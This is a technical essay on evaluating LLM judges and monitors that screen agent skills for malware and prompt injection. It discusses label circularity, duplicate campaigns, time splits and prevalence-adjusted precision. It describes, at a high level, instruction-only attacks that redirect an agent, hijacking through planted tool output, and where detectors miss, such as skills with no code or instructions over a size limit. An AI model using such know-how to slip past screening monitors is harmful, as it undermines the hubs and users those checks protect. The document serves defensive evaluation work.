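Code that steals a file leaves a record in the sandbox, but when an instruction changes what an agent says, the only evidence is the agent's reply, which has to be interpreted. For the 1,300 instruction-only attacks it generated, MalSkillBench relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini to read the reply and decide whether the agent had followed the attack, noticed and refused it, or carried on normally. The benchmark kept the skill in the first two cases.

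GPT-5.4-mini helped select the skills in the test set and was also the backend model for AI-Infra-Guard and skill-scanner when Guo and colleagues tested them. If it fails to recognize a certain kind of manipulation, skills that use it are less likely to enter the set, so the detectors are tested on fewer of them. Skills that the agent noticed and refused create a second bias, because attacks that one language model has already spotted are probably easier than average for another to detect. Both biases would raise the recall of LLM judges on instruction-only attacks.

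The test is only partly circular. The labelling model read the agent's reply, while the detectors read the skill. The generator had also written every candidate to be malicious, so the label does not depend on GPT-5.4-mini alone. Sharing a model gave the two detectors no obvious advantage, since Sentry's scanner did better than both on these attacks using a different company's model. The recalls of 74.8% and 83.1% are probably somewhat too high, by an unknown amount.

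A human check of the labels is weaker evidence than the perfect agreement suggests. Two researchers examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label, but all 300 had already passed the automatic check, and the researchers could see the labels. The sample included no benign or rejected skills, so a reviewer who always answered "malicious" would also have matched every verdict on whether a skill was malicious.

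*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) documents how visible labels can influence a review of agent behaviour. One reviewer examined 90 records of agent runs with the automatic labels visible, and confirmed all the labels in a single step for 67 of them. For one type of label, kappa was only 0.29. Raw agreement was much higher because 75 of the 81 human labels were negative, which makes agreement easy.

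Later evidence suggests that the MalSkillBench labels are good but imperfect. While studying detectors' misses, Yang and colleagues found that two of 150 generated skills from the collection had no malicious content. The true number could be higher, because they examined only skills that some detector had missed.

Evaluators can avoid much of the circularity. Liu and colleagues planted fake passwords and keys in their sandbox, so a skill that sends one to an outside address can be identified as malicious without a model's judgement. About 360 of the 1,300 instruction-only attacks in MalSkillBench attempt actions of this kind, such as stealing data or installing malware. The other 940 try to change the agent's role, goals or answers, and people need to label at least a random sample of them. The sample should also include benign skills and rejected candidates, and the reviewers should not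 see the automatic labels. It also helps to test judges whose backend model was not used for labelling.

### Counting campaigns instead of copies

Suppose a test set has 100 malicious skills, of which 80 are near-copies from one campaign and 20 are each by a different, unrelated author. A judge flags all 80 copies and 10 of the other 20.

| How the evaluator counts | Malicious items | Flagged | Recall |
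|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| One skill per campaign or author | 21 | 11 | 52% |

The judge is the same in both rows, but its recall fell by 38 points because the evaluator removed 79 copies of an attack that the judge recognizes. If the judge had missed the campaign, removing the copies would have raised its recall from 10% to 48%.

The copies also make the recall estimate look more precise than it is. If all 100 skills were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the recall of 90% would be about 83% to 94%. But there are only 21 independent attacks, and the interval for a recall of 11 out of 21 is about 32% to 72%.

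VirusTotal's score on the wild part of MalSkillBench could fall in the same way. If the 609 malware-delivery skills came from 20 campaigns, and VirusTotal caught all 20, it would have flagged 33 of 114 items. Its recall would be 29% instead of 87.9%. (The 20 is a guess, since nobody has published a count of the campaigns.)

Both ways of counting answer a real question. Recall per skill estimates the share of malicious uploads that a hub would block if the same campaigns continued. Recall per campaign is closer to the chance of catching the next unrelated attacker. An evaluator can report both, and should average within each campaign when the judge flags some copies but passes others:

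campaign recall = (1/C) × Σ (flagged skills in campaign c / all skills in campaign c), summed over the C campaigns.

Finding the copies is the hard part. Yang and colleagues computed a fingerprint from each skill's file paths and contents and removed exact matches, which cut the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench to 193. But this removed none of the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues, even though a single actor had made 85 of them from one template. Those 85 share 26 lines of text, but each imitates a different brand, so their fingerprints all differ.

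A common way to detect near-copies is the Jaccard index, which is the number of text fragments two skills share divided by the number of distinct fragments across both. If two skills have 400 fragments each and share 360, they have 440 distinct fragments, so the index is 360/440, or 0.82. *SkillCenter* (2026) applied this measure to overlapping five-word sequences with a threshold of 0.8. It identified 11.5% of its large skill library and about 27% of a collection from GitHub as near-duplicates.

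The number of duplicates found depends heavily on the matching method. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), exact matching removed 14.6% of 137,470 skills as duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one near-copy. The largest cluster contained 61,651 skills, too many to plausibly be one author's work. Clusters can grow this large when skill A resembles B and B resembles C, even though A and C have little in common.

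Similar text also does not prove a common author. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 11 sources of malicious skills, including MalSkillBench, and reduced 8,414 records to 7,539 distinct texts in 4,588 families with similar structure. They warn that a family may not match a campaign or an actor. If an attacker puts the same payload into 50 unrelated skills, those skills could fall into 50 families. To find campaigns, an evaluator should compare publisher accounts, download addresses and payloads as well as text.

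Merging sources also exposes contradictory labels. Wang and colleagues found 34 texts labeled malicious in one source and benign in another, and excluded them all. Anyone who then tunes a judge's prompt on part of the data should keep each group entirely in the tuning set or entirely in the test set. *SkillScreen* (2026) does this with structural families of malicious skills.

### Benign skills that look dangerous

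A judge can score well on benign skills if none of them does anything sensitive. The things detectors wrongly flag help show what a harder set should contain. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings behind their detectors' false alarms and attributed most of them to five causes.

| What the detector objected to | Share of findings | An innocent case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% | A phone-call skill sends its access key to the service that issued it |
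| Code that an attacker might exploit | 19% | A script runs a command using only the user's own input |
| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | The author left out an optional list of permissions |
| Text that sounds like an attack on the agent | 10% | The skill tells the agent to start the next stage without asking |
| Installation of software or remote code | 9% | The skill uses a developer tool's official installer |

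A benign set needs plenty of skills like these, and it also needs security tools. When Chen and colleagues scanned 138,133 real skills with fixed rules and statistics, the skills with the highest risk scores were mostly legitimate, such as tools for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). The 34 skills that Yang and colleagues reclassified from malicious to benign are also valuable, because one team of experts had already mistaken them for malicious skills.

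The benign half of MalSkillBench is the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues argue that errors on popular skills affect the most users and that attackers often imitate these skills. Both points are fair, but a hub mostly uses its judge on new uploads from unknown authors, and many of these will be less tidy than the most popular skills.

These 4,000 skills had also passed ClawHub's own security screening, which had already removed some of the skills that its scanners would wrongly flag. Those scanners, and any that resemble them, will therefore look better than they should on this set. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000, but this figure may be too low because ClawHub has used VirusTotal as one of its scanners.

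Wang and colleagues refused to count a skill as benign merely because a scanner or marketplace had not flagged it, which left 2,251 of 48,217 candidates. This rule makes the labels stronger, but 1,643 of the remaining skills came from a single dataset, so the range of benign skills is narrow.

When samples come from only a few sources, a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting malware, as Chow and colleagues found with Android app stores. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in each skill and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. Their best classifier scored 0.932 on a random split and 0.916 when they kept each malicious family on one side of the split, but only 0.665 on sources it had never seen. On those sources it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it wrongly flagged 62.4% of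 the benign ones, up from 9.4% on the random split. The score fell mainly because the classifier flagged unfamiliar benign skills, since removing related malware from the training data had made little difference.

MalSkillBench could reward this kind of shortcut because its generated malicious skills borrow their structure from skills on SkillsMP, while its benign skills come from ClawHub. Unless someone has tuned its prompt on the same collection, a prompted judge is less exposed because it has no labelled examples from which to learn this difference.

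Matched pairs of malicious and benign skills address the problem directly. Yang and colleagues used the Skill-Inject benchmark to build 100 malicious skills by inserting attacks into 20 ordinary ones, and kept the 20 originals as the benign set. A judge that flags only the altered version of a skill has detected something in the attack, while one that flags both versions is probably reacting to the skill's normal function.

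### Six detectors on a cleaned set

Yang and colleagues combined many of these precautions. Their final set has 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Only 243 of the malicious skills were found in the wild, so the pooled results mostly reflect synthetic attacks. The set is also 60% malicious, a far higher share than a hub would have.

Skill-vetter with the Qwen3.6 model had the highest F1. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones, with 62 misses and 37 false alarms. Among the detectors that hubs run, skill-scanner did best, with a recall of 95.1% and a false positive rate of 17.8%. ClawHub's rule engine had no false alarms, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills.

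The 93.0% did not carry over to another benchmark. When Yang and colleagues later ran the same version of skill-vetter, with the same model, on 154 malicious skills from SkillSafetyBench, it missed about 109, a recall of roughly 29%. SkillSafetyBench's developers designed its attacks to make agents behave unsafely, and many may look unlike the attacks in the other seven datasets. A pooled score can therefore depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes.

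In most of their misses, detectors that use only rules failed to detect the malicious content, either because no rule covered the behaviour or because the attack was in plain English. Detectors with a language model identified the malicious content in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector, but then rated it too low or dismissed it.

For skill-vetter, this happened in 151 of 177 misses across three backend models. In 92 of them, the judge let the skill through because the folder contained no executable code, even though the attack was in the written instructions. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a correct finding in 324 of its 412 misses, often because it treated the problem as out of scope. In 39 of skill-scanner's 200 misses, the skill's instructions exceeded the size limit, so the language model never received them.

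An evaluator who saves only the final verdicts would count all of these as the same error. Saving the findings and logs as well would show whether a judge needs to read more of the skill, recognize more attacks or give its own findings more weight in the verdict.

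## Splitting the data by time when the judge is a pretrained model

Pendlebury and colleagues could split their dataset of Android apps at a single date because DREBIN learned only from the apps they gave it. An LLM judge draws on its backend model's training data, its prompt, any rules and examples, and sometimes the web. Each of these has its own date, and a skill is new to the judge only if it is newer than all of them.

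### Dating what a judge knows

The backend's knowledge cutoff is inexact. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested language models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates after which their answers became sharply worse. For GPT-OSS-120B this date was September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model gave September 2021 when asked for its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024, but its declared cutoff of January 2025 reflects only the second.

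A time-aware split still works if the model's training data ends before the cutoff its developer declared, but it can fail if later rounds of training added newer text. The release date is therefore a safer dividing line than the cutoff, because a model that anyone can download cannot contain text written after its release. Using the release date leaves less test data, however. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives a cutoff of January 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives a release date of 19 February 2026, so splitting at the release date removes 13 months of data from the test set.

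Even the release date is uncertain for a model that runs only on a provider's servers, because the provider can update the model without renaming it. The exact version also affects the score. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) tested one hate speech detection method with three dated versions from OpenAI's GPT-4 line and reported recall of 82%, 41% and 62%.

In a judge for agent skills, the prompt will often be the newest part, and someone who edits it in June may have read about every campaign up to June. The same is true of anyone who edits the rules, adds examples to the prompt, or chooses a threshold.

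A judge's knowledge is harder to date when it can search the web. If an evaluator tests it in December on a malicious skill uploaded in July, the judge may find the report that got the skill removed, which did not exist at upload. Google lists search and URL reading among Gemini 3.1 Pro's supported functions, so an evaluator has to check whether they are on. Antivirus lookups and skillspector's live vulnerability database leak later knowledge in the same way.

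### Putting every test item after the latest date

The dates combine into one rule. If T is the latest date on which any part of the judge could have learned something, then

T = max(backend release, last prompt edit, last rule edit, newest example, last threshold change),

and every test item must have first appeared after T. In the example below, only the backend's date is real.

| Part of the judge | Date |
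|---|---|
| Release of the exact backend version | 19 February 2026 |
| Newest example in the prompt | 28 April 2026 |
| Last edit of the prompt | 11 May 2026 |
| Last edit of the rules | 2 June 2026 |
| Last change to the threshold | 20 June 2026 |

Here T is 20 June, so the test can use skills that first appeared from 21 June onwards. Splitting at the backend's cutoff instead would have let in 17 months of skills that the people writing the prompt could have seen. The full procedure is as follows:

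1. Save the exact backend version, prompt, rules, examples, settings and threshold, and work out T.
2. Date each skill by its first appearance anywhere, since an old skill may reach a second hub months later. If an author has updated a skill, date the version under test.
3. Group malicious skills into campaigns. Score campaigns that began before T separately, because a July copy of a May attack is new only as a file.
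4. Draw the benign skills from the same months as the malicious ones, as Pendlebury and colleagues require.
5. Turn off web access and live lookups, or replay results saved when each skill was uploaded.
6. Run the test without changing the judge. If anyone edits the prompt after seeing the results, T moves to the date of that edit and the test set is used up.

If the judge uses search in production, turning off the web in step 5 means the test measures a different and possibly weaker judge. Saved lookups avoid this problem, but only a hub that has been saving them can use them.

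The last step is the easiest to get wrong. A team that tries ten prompts on the newest skills and reports the best result has tuned on its test set.

### The case that prompted judges resist drift

There is good reason to expect a prompted judge to lose accuracy more slowly over time than a trained classifier. Malware authors often change their code but rarely change their aims, and a language model can reason about the purpose of an action. For example, a text message sent without the user's knowledge is suspicious whichever system function sends it.

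A language model's general knowledge can also protect it against accidental correlations in the data. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026) describes a dataset in which the word "Spotify" occurred only in malware. A classifier trained on that data could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, whereas a language model has learned from pretraining that Spotify is a music service.

*Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs each Android app for two minutes in an emulator and records screenshots, the state of the interface and calls to system functions. Three LLM agents each examine one kind of evidence and a fourth gives the verdict, with no training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% on apps from each year from 2017 to 2021. The accuracy of CL-Malware, a classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%.

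Moirae's accuracy looks steadier than its recall, which fell to about 77% in 2021. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to malicious behaviour that never triggered during the two minutes.

The two accuracies also come from different mixes of apps. The pooled results for 2017 to 2021 imply that about 25% of Moirae's test apps were malware, against about 50% for CL-Malware. With 25% malware, a detector that labels every app benign is 75% accurate.

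| Apps from 2017 to 2021 | Moirae | CL-Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as published | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| F1, as published | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 83% | 86% |
| False positive rate, implied by the published figures | 9% | 16% |
| F1 if 25% of the apps were malware | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Moirae has the higher published accuracy and CL-Malware the higher published F1, but neither comparison is fair. On the same mix, Moirae does better because it raises fewer false alarms, though its lead is much smaller than the 2021 figures alone suggest.

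*MARD*, an earlier system from the same group (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar claim. Its LLM agents direct conventional code-analysis tools, and the group reports an F1 above 84% in every year from 2017 to 2021. The yearly test sets were probably tiny. The lowest recall, 82.05%, matches 32 detections out of 39 malicious apps, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 91%, so a test of this size could easily miss a ten-point decline. The size of the baseline's drop is also uncertain. The baseline, CL-Malware, was 71.43% accurate on 2021 apps in the MARD study and 61.50% accurate in the Moirae study, although both groups of apps came from AndroZoo.

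### Why old apps cannot settle it

The bigger problem is the age of the apps. MARD's verdicts came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Saul and colleagues give the Gemini 3 series a cutoff of January 2025, at least three years after the newest app in the test. The Moirae study gives no cutoffs for its backends, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1. But Pęzik and colleagues found that the answers of GLM-4.5, an older model in the GLM family, stayed reliable up to about the start of 2025, so GLM-5.1's knowledge is unlikely to stop before 2021.

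CL-Malware therefore had to classify 2021 apps using training data that ended in 2016, while the language models' training data extended years past 2021. The language models could benefit from this even without having memorized any app, because their training data probably included analyses of the malware families, lists of malicious package names and documentation for Android functions introduced in 2019 or 2020.

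A flat line from 2017 to 2021 could mean that language models reason well about unfamiliar malware, or that their training data covered all five years. These explanations predict different results only for apps newer than the training cutoff, and neither study tested any. For the earlier years, a fairer comparison would be a classifier trained on apps up to the backend's cutoff date.

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security from 2023 and 2024 and found that test data had leaked, or had probably leaked, into training in 47 of them. They also deliberately added 20% of the test items to the fine-tuning data of models that look for software vulnerabilities, which raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

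### Tests on both sides of the cutoff

Saul and colleagues came closest to a direct test with malware. In their system, Gemini reads reports of what Windows programs did in a sandbox and writes detection rules from the malicious ones. The team keeps only rules that raise no false alarms on 7,006 benign files. Rules written from malware seen up to September 2019 caught 94.2% of the malware from the following year. The team then had Gemini write new rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026, and those rules caught 93.9% of another 589 samples first seen that year.

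This is good evidence that memorized samples did not produce the first score. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the team rewrote the rules using malware from the same year as the test, an advantage that a judge with a prompt unchanged since 2025 would not have. The team also had no new benign files, so the false positive rate on 2026 software is unknown.

Chawla and Prasad (2026) got a much worse result in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the decompiled code of Windows programs and asked it whether each program was malware. Recall was 74.4% on files from 2017 and 59.2% on files from 2025. The false positive rate was 14.3% on both sets, although the 2025 figure comes from only 28 benign files.

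The 15-point drop in recall is too large to be chance, but time may not be the cause. The 2017 malware was all backdoors, while the 2025 malware came from 49 families and included many password stealers. When Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned the model on 200 files from 2017, its recall on the 2025 files rose to 84.2%. Training on old examples was enough to reverse the whole drop, so the model's lack of exposure to new malware probably wasn't the main problem.

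Results from related tasks are also mixed. *Patch-to-PoC (2026)* measured how often LLM agents could reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agents reproduced 28 of 58 flaws (48%) from before the model's cutoff and 19 of 42 (45%) from after it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a true drop of 20 percentage points.

In *CVE-Factory (2026)*, models did worse at repairing vulnerabilities disclosed after their release, mainly because they were less familiar with the surrounding software. One model needed an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit, up from 6.4. A judge of skills could have the same problem. If a skill sends an access key to a service that launched after the cutoff, the judge may not recognize that the key belongs to that service, and so may flag a benign skill as malicious. A test using only new malware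 would miss these false positives.

Most of these comparisons are flawed because the newer items may also be harder. An evaluator can separate difficulty from missing knowledge by running two backends with different cutoffs on the same skills. For example, backend A's cutoff could fall between the two periods and backend B's after both.

| | Recall, earlier skills | Recall, later skills | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
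| Backend A | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Backend B | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

B has training data from both periods, so its 5-point drop estimates how much harder the later skills are. The other 7 points of A's drop estimate the effect of its missing knowledge. This works only if the increase in difficulty is similar for both backends, so it is better to test several pairs than one.

### From one benchmark to another

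A change of benchmark can test whether a detector has learned something general, although it is not a test of time. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same thing as the ROC-AUC in the twelve-year Android results. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals

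AUROC = P(malicious score > benign score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal),

for one malicious and one benign item picked at random. If three malicious items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two benign items score 0.5 and 0.2, the malicious item wins in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the formula reduces to (recall + 1 − false positive rate)/2.

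Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used AUROC to study detectors that examine an agent's actions to tell whether an attacker has hijacked it by planting instructions in a tool's output. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs of real agents from AgentDojo, of which 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were benign.

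They compared these detectors with AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It uses a language model to compare each new action with earlier actions and the user's request, and to decide whether the action serves a goal the user did not set. Nobody had trained the monitor on either benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
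|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour counts | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour counts and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Neural network on the meaning of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 | not trained |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 | not trained |

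All five trained detectors did no better than chance on the new benchmark. Most of them learned AgentDojo well when trained on it (last column), so the task was possible. Anyone choosing a detector by its AgentDrift score would have picked the word-based one and rejected the monitor.

The word-based detector had mostly learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign runs and under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and no benign ones. AlignmentCheck judges the agent's actions and never reads the tool output that contains those phrases. This may be why it transferred, though the experiment cannot prove it.

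Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so its developers may have improved the prompt with that benchmark in mind, which a knowledge cutoff would not reveal. The backend model, Llama 3.3, is less likely to have memorized the AgentDojo runs, because Pęzik and colleagues put its cutoff at about October 2023 and all the runs came from agent models dated April 2024 or later. Under the rule for T, AgentDojo still fails as a test of this monitor because of the prompt.

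A good AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Under Meta's decision rule, the monitor with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged 3.8% of the benign AgentDojo runs but 31.3% of the benign AgentDrift runs, some of which were designed to be difficult. The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction and does not include an adaptive attacker.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

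*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 18 combined datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads. Under five-fold cross-validation, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained it on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset (after merging two closely related ones), the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the fall was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

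The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. On a dataset called jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it did not. On another, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Part of the drop occurred because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing a prompt's source was enough to label it. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on average across five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

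These were trained classifiers, but Fomin's results don't suggest that prompted judges avoid the problem. He also used Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge, with four wordings of the prompt. Depending on the wording, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), with false positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the best usable prompt caught 46%, and the trained classifier caught 68% even on datasets left out of its training. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, so a current judge may do much better. Still, a judge that hasn't been trained for the task may generalize poorly, and choosing among four prompts on the test data could inflate a score as much as training on it.

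### When too few new samples exist

An evaluator may have only a handful of newer malicious skills for testing a judge that was updated last week. If the judge catches 18 of 20 independent campaigns, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. The evaluator can supplement this test with older skills, holding out whole groups of them when writing the prompt, rules and examples and when setting the threshold.

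| Group held out | What this tests | What it fails to test |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | Attacks that nobody used to tune the judge | Techniques invented since, and attacks already in the backend's training data |
| Authors | Reliance on one author's style or habits | One attacker with several accounts, or payloads copied between authors |
| Hubs | Different formats, subjects and screening | Skills posted on several hubs, or changes that affect every hub at once |
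| Datasets | Other teams' labels and ways of building attacks | Which difference caused a drop, or any weakness the datasets share |

Holding out campaigns is the most useful of these for malicious skills, because it removes the near-copies that inflate a judge's score. In Saul and colleagues' test on Windows malware, for example, their system missed between 3% and 7% of malware each month from families it had already seen, but between 5% and 26% from new families.

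A held-out group is a weak test if it closely resembles the rest of the data. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole tasks from AgentDrift, no detector's AUROC changed detectably, because the remaining tasks used the same tools. When they held out a whole domain with all its tools, the AUROC of the detector that reads sequences of tool calls fell from at least 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.74. Evaluators should therefore report how much a held-out group overlaps with the rest of the data, for example in scripts, download addresses or tools.

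Testers cannot hold data out of the backend after it has been trained. If developers wrote the prompt without looking at any samples, no group influenced the prompt and all groups were equally exposed to the backend, so holding one out changes nothing. Reporting the score for each group is still useful, because a judge that catches 95% of attacks on one hub and 60% on another will probably not match its average on a third.

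A hub can run a real test over time with an older version of the judge. If it kept its March prompt and the backend it used then, it can run that judge on every skill published since March and track its score by month. The result applies only to the March judge, because the score may change differently with a new backend or prompt. The hub can report the monthly scores beside the current judge's score on the few skills newer than T.

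## Choosing a realistic share of malicious components and a usable threshold

Recall is the share of malicious skills that a judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags. A hub that acts on these flags needs to know what share of them are correct, which also depends on how rare malicious skills are.

### From recall and false positives to precision

Let R be the judge's recall, F its false positive rate and π the prevalence. Out of N skills, πN are malicious, and the judge flags RπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags F(1 − π)N of those. So

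precision = Rπ / [Rπ + F(1 − π)].

On the cleaned set from Yang and colleagues, the version of skill-vetter with the best F1 had a recall of 93.0% and a false positive rate of 6.3%. The table applies those rates to 100,000 skills.

| Prevalence | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the test set) | 55,800 | 2,520 | 96% |
| 1% | 930 | 6,237 | 13% |
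| 0.16% | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a reviewer would have to open about 43 flagged skills to find one that is malicious. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from about 2.3% to 2.5%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, roughly a fortieth of its measured value.

Low prevalence can also change which detector looks best. The F1 scores and test precision below come from Yang and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formula.

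| Detector | F1 in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 0.94 | 96% | 13% | 2.3% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 0.92 | 89% | 5% | 0.8% |
| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 82% | 3% | 0.5% |
| ClawHub-Mod | 0.14 | 100% | at least 10% | at least 1.8% |

ClawHub-Mod flagged none of the 591 benign skills, so its false positive rate is probably below 0.65%, and the last row uses that limit. It has by far the lowest F1 of the four because it misses almost all malicious skills, but it may be the only one a hub could safely allow to block skills without review.

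Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, made the same calculation for an LLM judge that monitors coding agents. The judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs. They estimated that its precision would be 60% if 8.1% of runs were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of 15%.

### Estimating how many skills are malicious

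Nobody has read every skill on a large hub, so researchers use quick checks to pick out candidates and closely examine only those. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. They searched the files for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or runs a downloaded script, and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. Sandbox runs and manual review narrowed these to the 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection.

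The figure could be too low because the team never ran the other 94,093 skills during the search. For a separate test, two researchers checked 150 of them and replaced 12 because they disagreed about the label. But even if all 150 were benign, that would be compatible with a malicious share of up to 2%, or about 1,900 more malicious skills.

It could also be too low because the sandbox missed attacks among the candidates, or too high because Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the 157. The table shows how much these choices matter for the judge with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate.

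| Skills counted as malicious | Number | Prevalence | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that Yang and colleagues confirmed | 95 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| Those that Liu and colleagues confirmed | 157 | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| The 157 plus the estimated missed attacks | about 235 | 0.24% | 3.4% |
| All of these plus candidates whose triggers never fired | about 4,080 | 4.2% | 39% |

The share in the last row is almost certainly too high. Liu and colleagues call these candidates dormant malware in one place, but a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of an attack. With any of the shares in the first three rows, nearly all of this judge's flags would be wrong.

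The estimate also goes out of date quickly. A later crawl by the same team found 12.6 times as many skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that most of the skills listed on ClawHub in June had appeared within two months. A single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, and without those 85 the January figure would have been 0.07%.

### Why counts of one hub differ by a factor of 39

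Other teams have reported much higher figures, mostly for ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) gives two counts from February, taken as the hub grew. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted confirmed malicious skills, and *ClawdPwned* reports likely ones. The last row of the table uses the hub's own automated verdicts from 31 May, which Koc and colleagues published.

| Source | Malicious | Examined | Share |
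|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | 0.31% |

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a still higher early estimate from Bitdefender, of about 17%.

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical-level issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share they confirmed as malicious. Counting every skill with a critical issue as malicious would give a far higher prevalence from the same data.

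Timing probably matters more. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Suppose a hub normally receives 1,000 skills a week, five of them malicious, and one account adds 677 malicious skills in a single week. The malicious share rises from 0.5% to 41%. If the judge catches the added skills at its usual rate, its precision rises from 7% to 91% that week and falls back when the campaign ends.

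A judge that screens uploads also receives malicious skills that never reach the public catalogue or that the hub soon removes. Prevalence among uploads can therefore be much higher than among listed skills, and a hub should estimate it from its own submissions. An outside evaluator without access to those submissions can report precision at several assumed prevalences, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

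### ClawHub's audits flag nearly half the hub

Yang and colleagues collected the audits that ClawHub publishes for about 85,000 skills. skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of them, and AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one high-risk finding for 28.0%. If 1% of the skills are malicious and skillspector flagged all of them, 0.01/0.458, or 2.2%, of its warnings concern a malicious skill. If 0.16% are malicious, that share is at most 0.35%.

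The share of skills that a detector flags, q, equals Rπ + F(1 − π). Solving for prevalence gives

π = (q − F)/(R − F).

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, skillspector with GPT-5.4 had a recall of 94.2% and a false positive rate of 22.2%. At those rates, skillspector's 45.8% flag rate on ClawHub would mean that 33% of the hub is malicious. The rates for the other backends imply an even higher share. No count of malicious components on ClawHub comes close to 33%, so the test's false positive rate is almost certainly wrong for the hub. If prevalence is 1%, skillspector's false positive rate on ClawHub is at least 45%, twice the rate in the test.

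A hub can estimate its judge's false positive rate with little effort by running the judge on 1,000 randomly chosen skills. When malicious skills are rare, nearly all the flags are false, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. If the judge flags 63 of the 1,000 skills and at most 10 are malicious, its false positive rate in that sample is between 5.4% and 6.4%.

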